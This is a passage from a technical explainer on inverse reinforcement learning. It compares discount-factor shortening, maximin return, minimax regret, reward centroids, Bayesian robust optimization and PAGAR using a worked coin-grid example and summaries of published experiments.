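These results can be reconciled with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inferred reward. The theorem assumes unlimited demonstrations, so a shorter horizon has no overfitting to prevent. It also concerns whether the reward ranks policies correctly under the true discount factor. Xu and colleagues test only whether the policy acts like the expert, and they train it in the same environment and with the same shortened discount factor that they used to infer the reward, so a reward can pass this test while misrepresenting what the expert wants.

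Suppose a demonstrator in layout B doesn't discount and values the coin at 1, so it walks straight to the exit. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 can fit this behavior with any coin weight up to about 2.6. If the program returns 2.5, a policy trained with a discount factor of 0.5 walks past the coin, like the demonstrator. A policy trained on the same reward without discounting fetches the coin and loses 1.

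A shortened horizon is therefore reasonable for imitating behaviour from few demonstrations, as long as the reward is used with the discount factor it was learned with. It is a poor choice for finding out what somebody values, or for producing a reward that other people will use with their own discount factor.

### Choosing how strict to be

Engineers can choose the strength of a constraint without knowing the true reward by holding back some of the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues learned rewards from 80% of the data with 20 discount factors, and kept the discount factor whose policy best matched the expert's actions in the remaining 20%. This choice did almost as well as the best one made with access to the expert's action in every state, and clearly better than the true discount factor.

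The held-back demonstrations should come from the kind of setting where the reward will be used. If they come from the same layout as the training data, they favour a constraint that works in that layout. In the coin grid, a single held-back demonstration from layout B can show that a penalty has pushed the coin's weight too low, while demonstrations from layout A can't.

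## Training a policy that works under many candidate rewards

The methods so far produce a single reward. An engineer can instead keep all the rewards that fit the demonstrations and train one policy to do reasonably well under each.

Suppose an optimal expert's demonstrations in layouts A and C of the coin grid show only that the coin's weight w lies between −2 and 8. In layout B, the straight path earns 2 and the detour earns w, so the detour is the better choice only for candidate rewards with w above 2.

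### Three ways to decide

Let J_r(π) be the expected return of policy π under the candidate reward r. Three rules are common:

- *Maximin return* picks the policy whose lowest return over the set is highest: max_π min_r J_r(π).
- *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest: min_π max_r [max_π′ J_r(π′) − J_r(π)].
- The *reward centroid* is the average of all the rewards in the set, and the engineer trains a policy on it. Because returns are linear in the reward, this policy also has the highest average return and the lowest average regret.

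Let p be the probability of taking the detour. The lowest return is 2 − 4p, at w = −2, so maximin return sets p to 0. The regret is 6(1 − p) if w = 8 and 4p if w = −2. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.6. The centroid has w = 3, so a policy trained on it always takes the detour.

| Rule | Probability of detour | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average regret | Return if w = 4 |
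|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Minimax regret | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Centroid | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The largest regret of 2.4 is an average over episodes. In a single episode, the minimax regret policy can still lose 6 by skipping a coin worth 8. If the policy can't randomise, the minimax regret policy also takes the detour, because the largest regret from the detour is 4, compared with 6 from skipping the coin.

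In layout A, the expert's policy satisfies all three rules because it is optimal under every reward in the set. The choice of rule matters mainly when the policy will run in a new environment.

### Why the set needs limits

Demonstrations alone rarely give a range with both a lower and an upper limit. If the step penalty, the exit reward and the coin's weight are all unknown, any reward that fits the demonstrations still fits when multiplied by any positive number, and each policy's regret is multiplied by the same number. Every policy in layout B has some regret under at least one of these rewards, so every policy's largest regret is infinite and the rule ranks them all equally.

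One remedy is to consider only rewards between −1 and 1. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that it isn't clear what bias this introduces compared with other limits. The choice of limits can change the policy. If the upper limit on w is 18 instead of 8, the minimax regret policy takes the detour 80% of the time. If the limit is 5, it takes the detour 43% of the time, and the centroid falls to 1.5, so a policy trained on the centroid goes straight.

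Adding a constant to one candidate reward can also change which policy maximin return chooses. Suppose only the weights −2 and 8 remain, and we add a bonus of 20 per episode to the reward with the weight of −2. The bonus has no effect on behaviour, so no demonstration can rule it out. The straight path now earns 22 under the first reward and 2 under the second, while the detour earns 18 and 8, so maximin return switches to the detour. Such bonuses don't affect regret or the centroid's choice, though both rules still depend on the scale of each candidate.

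### Trading the average against the worst cases

With a probability for each candidate reward, an engineer can choose something between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise

λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ]

where ψ is the policy's return under a reward drawn from the posterior distribution that Bayesian IRL produces. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 1 − α of cases. Setting λ = 1 is the same as training on the average reward, and λ = 0 counts only the worst cases.

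If every w from −2 to 8 is equally likely and α is 0.95, the worst 5% of cases for the detour are weights from −2 to −1.5, which average −1.75. The detour scores 3λ − 1.75(1 − λ) and the straight path scores 2, so the policy takes the detour if λ is above 0.79.

Bayesian IRL usually supplies a list of sampled rewards, for which Brown and colleagues use an equivalent definition:

CVaR_α[ψ] = max_σ ( σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / (1 − α) )

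The best σ is roughly the cut-off for the worst cases. In this form, the problem is a linear program, which a laptop can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

A second version replaces the return with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. Constants then cancel, but the subtraction can also change which policy is chosen. Suppose the expert's feature counts come from layout A, where it earns 2 + w. In layout B, the straight path falls short of that by w, and the detour always falls short by 2. In the worst 5% of cases for the straight path, the coin is now worth about 7.75, so the policy takes the detour for every λ. This version treats collecting the coin as a standard to match, although the expert may have collected it only because it was on the way.

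In their 2020 experiments, Brown and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties. The single demonstration stayed on white cells. With λ = 1, the policy took a shortcut through red cells. With λ = 0, the version based on the return still crossed one red cell, because white cells might carry penalties too, while the version based on the demonstrator avoided red cells entirely. Both versions did better than maximum entropy IRL and an older maximin method, on average and in the worst cases. But the researchers scored all the policies by the sampled rewards, which their method optimises, so the comparison doesn't show which policy would do best under a true reward.

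*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to robots with continuous movements. After each round of practice, the program scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, those rewards count six times as much as the others.

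The rewards were learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In one task, a simulated robot had to pick up rubbish while staying inside a white area. The new method collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for a policy trained on the average reward and 3.4 for behaviour cloning. The average reward was about as high for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish. Some of the sampled rewards penalised being in the white area, so a policy that just stayed there did badly under them.

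A test with a robot arm is closer to layout B. The demonstrations never entered a certain region, so the region's sampled weight ranged from −1 to 1. In new layouts, this region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The policy trained on the average reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, while the new method's policy spent 1.7. Both reached the target about equally well.

These results are encouraging, but Javed and colleagues reported results with the best λ they had tried for the rubbish task (0.8) and a boxing game (0.3). An engineer who can't check against a true reward therefore has no obvious default.

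### PAGAR: fitting the task instead of the data

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) introduces Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), a method that applies minimax regret without needing probabilities. PAGAR starts from the distinction between fitting the data and fitting the task. A reward fits the data if the expert does well under it compared with other policies. It fits the task if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. The reward that fits the data best may not fit the task.

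*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives a small example in which an agent makes one choice that matters and must reach each of two states with a probability of at least one half. The candidate rewards give a weight of ω to the first state and 1 − ω to the second. The reward that best fits the demonstrations has ω = 1, but its optimal policy reaches the second state less than a quarter of the time. To succeed, the agent has to choose one of its actions with a probability between 0.5 and 0.70. Minimax regret over a wide enough set of candidates finds such a policy. The example suits PAGAR unusually well, though, because any single reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and no deterministic policy can succeed here.

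In its basic form, the candidate set contains every reward r for which

J_r(demonstrations) − max_π J_r(π) ≥ δ

With δ = 0, the expert has to be optimal. With δ = −1, the expert may fall short of optimal by 1, which in layout A moves the lower limit on w from −2 to −3. A wider set of candidate rewards is more likely to include one that fits the task if the expert is imperfect or the model of the expert is wrong. But it also makes the policy less likely to take the detour in layout B. With w between −3 and 8, the minimax-regret policy takes it only 55% of the time, and the largest regret rises to 2.7.

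PAGAR trains two policies. The protagonist is the one the engineer will use, and the antagonist estimates how well a policy could do under the current reward. The program repeats these steps:

1. Run both policies in the environment.
2. Train the antagonist on the current reward.
3. Train the protagonist on the same reward, using its own experience and, with suitable reweighting, the antagonist's.
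4. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty that keeps the reward in the candidate set. Go back to step 1.

In layout B, a search for the worst reward would move between w = 8, which penalizes the straight path, and w = −2, which penalizes the detour. At the solution, the search uses w = 8 40% of the time and w = −2 60% of the time. The average weight is then 2, so the protagonist can't gain by changing its behaviour. Neither reward alone would produce the same policy, so the engineer has to rerun the whole procedure for a new layout.

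### When PAGAR's guarantee applies

The guarantee assumes that some policy has a regret of at most ρ under every candidate reward. The protagonist minimises the largest regret, so its own regret is also at most ρ under every candidate. If one candidate fits the task, and every unacceptable policy has a regret above ρ under that candidate, the protagonist must be acceptable.

Zhou and Li's theorem is more detailed. For a reward that fits the task, let U_low be the lowest return of any acceptable policy. Let U_high be the highest threshold for which policies that score above it are also better at the task than those that score below it. The theorem has two conditions:

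- The set contains at least one reward that fits the task. Among such rewards, the largest gap between the best return and U_high is smaller than the smallest gap between U_high and U_low.
- LW − δ is no larger than the gap between the best return and U_high for each reward that fits the task. For each of the other rewards, it is smaller than the smallest gap between U_high and U_low.

W is the distance between the demonstrations and the closest behaviour any policy can produce, and L limits how fast the return changes with that distance. The regret of the policy closest to the demonstrations is therefore at most LW − δ, which replaces ρ.

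For example, suppose a policy is acceptable in layout B if it takes the detour at least half the time. If the coin is worth 4, every unacceptable policy has a regret of more than 1. With w between −2 and 8, every policy has a largest regret of at least 2.4, so the simple argument doesn't guarantee that the minimax regret policy is acceptable, although it is. If w were between 1 and 8, the minimax regret policy's largest regret would be 0.86, which is below 1, so the guarantee would hold.

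An engineer can't check these conditions directly, because that requires knowing which rewards fit the task. Zhou and Li think the conditions are most likely to hold for tasks that an agent either completes or fails, and they suggest adjusting δ by trial and error. They also think it is reasonable to assume that the expert's policy has low regret under all the candidates. That is plausible in the original environment, but a new environment may have no such policy, as in Layout B.

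### How PAGAR performed

In 2024, Zhou and Li tested PAGAR on small mazes where the agent sees only nearby cells and the objects move between episodes. They combined it with two adversarial imitation methods, GAIL and VAIL. With ten demonstrations, the combined versions learned good policies in fewer steps than the originals. With one demonstration, they tested only the VAIL version, which learned much faster than VAIL alone.

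The transfer test used ten demonstrations from one maze to train policies in three others, two with more walls and one with four rooms. PAGAR did better than GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn.

On simulated robots that could practise freely, PAGAR reached about the same performance as f-IRL in fewer iterations. They also tested offline control, where a program learns only from recorded data. Here they added PAGAR to a method called RECOIL and ran each version with four seeds:

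| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 ± 2.7 | 111.2 ± 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.8 ± 17.6 | 92.9 ± 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 108.4 ± 0.0 | 108.4 ± 0.1 |
| Ant | 113.3 ± 2.8 | 121 ± 5.9 |

On HalfCheetah, where the result looks most impressive, PAGAR may mainly have prevented one bad run, which would still be useful. Three runs near 90 and one near 54 would produce the same average and spread as those reported for RECOIL.

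The maze results are better evidence about transfer than the robot results, because the robots' environments didn't change. But the comparisons are with methods that train on a single reward at a time, so they don't show whether minimax regret works better than averaging the candidate rewards, or how much of the gain comes from having a second policy that explores. They also don't measure the largest regret over the candidate set, so it isn't clear how close the training came to solving the minimax problem.

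### Averaging without prior knowledge

Lazzati and Metelli argue that averaging over the candidate rewards is a reasonable compromise between trusting an arbitrary one and preparing for the worst one. But the average depends on how the rewards are weighted, and a prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies even before the first demonstration. Suppose a commuter can take a bus, or take a train and then choose between two connections. With random rewards, the train is the better choice more than half the time, because the commuter can pick the better connection.

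An alternative is to limit the values of states and the differences in value between actions, instead of the rewards. If the expert is optimal, every deterministic policy then corresponds to an equal volume of rewards. Similar results hold for the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models of the expert.

The centroid of the feasible set then has a simple formula. For a maximum entropy expert it is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

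up to scale and a constant. The feasible rewards differ only by shaping terms, which are symmetric around zero and cancel in the average. For an optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there. In states the expert never visits, all actions get the same reward.

Finding the optimal expert's centroid takes little data. If the expert visits 20 states and reaches the rarest of them in 10% of its trajectories, about 60 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

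However, the centroid for the maximum entropy expert is the reward that Fu and colleagues found to transfer badly, because it amounts to behaviour cloning. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, and defend it as the choice that minimises average error when nothing else is known. In their simulations, they reversed the effect of every movement on a 10 × 10 grid. Under the new policies, the agent mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. The simulations don't measure the policies' regret, and the method so far works only when a program can list all the states.

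The two kinds of centroid come from different assumptions by the engineer. When only the coin's weight is unknown, the centroid is an ordinary reward with a weight of 3, and the engineer can train a policy on it in any layout. When every state and action can have its own reward, averaging leaves little except the expert's habits. A good list of features probably matters more here than the averaging rule.

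### Putting a number on the possible loss

Minimax regret also measures how useful the demonstrations are. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the *uninformativeness* of the data for a task as the smallest worst-case loss that anyone can guarantee. For choosing a policy, uninformativeness is 0 in layout A and 2.4 in layout B. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*.

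The Rob-ReL algorithm has the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M across the candidate rewards and returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, so the error is at most (M − m)/2. In layout B, the detour's advantage over the straight path is between −4 and 6, so the estimate is 1 and the error is at most 5.

In the paper's example, a simulated person named Alice values three kinds of object on a road. One demonstration and five comparisons were consistent with differences between two policies from −0.62 to 1.02. Because that range includes both positive and negative numbers, Alice could have preferred either policy, which a single fitted reward would not have shown. Rob-ReL returned 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary candidate reward could have produced an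 error of 1.64.

An engineer can use the same calculation to compare a trained policy with a reference policy when the true reward is unknown. In layout B, a policy that goes straight might earn up to 6 less than one that takes the detour. Like Brown and Niekum's bound, this figure can be far too low if the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

Maximin return often makes the policy too cautious. In layout B, a single candidate with w = −2 keeps the policy on the straight path, even if the upper limit on w is a million. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Counting only the worst cases can also make training unstable. In one of the 2021 experiments, a policy trained this way (λ = 0) did worse than one trained with λ = 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases.

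The objection is weaker against minimax regret, which counts a missed gain as a loss. As the upper limit on w rises, the policy takes the detour more often. But minimax regret still gives an implausible candidate as much influence as a plausible one. If the engineer has good reason to think w is near 4, taking the straight path 40% of the time is a waste.

Averaging has a different weakness. There is only one true reward, so the errors from averaging don't cancel out over many episodes as random variation does. If w is really −2, a policy trained on the centroid loses 4 in every episode on every robot that runs it.

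How cautious a policy should be therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Maximizing average return is probably good enough for the vacuum cleaner, since a mistake does little harm and its owner can correct it. For the car, it makes sense to give up some average return to avoid the worst outcomes. If every policy's largest regret is unacceptable, the engineer needs more information, such as a demonstration in the new layout.
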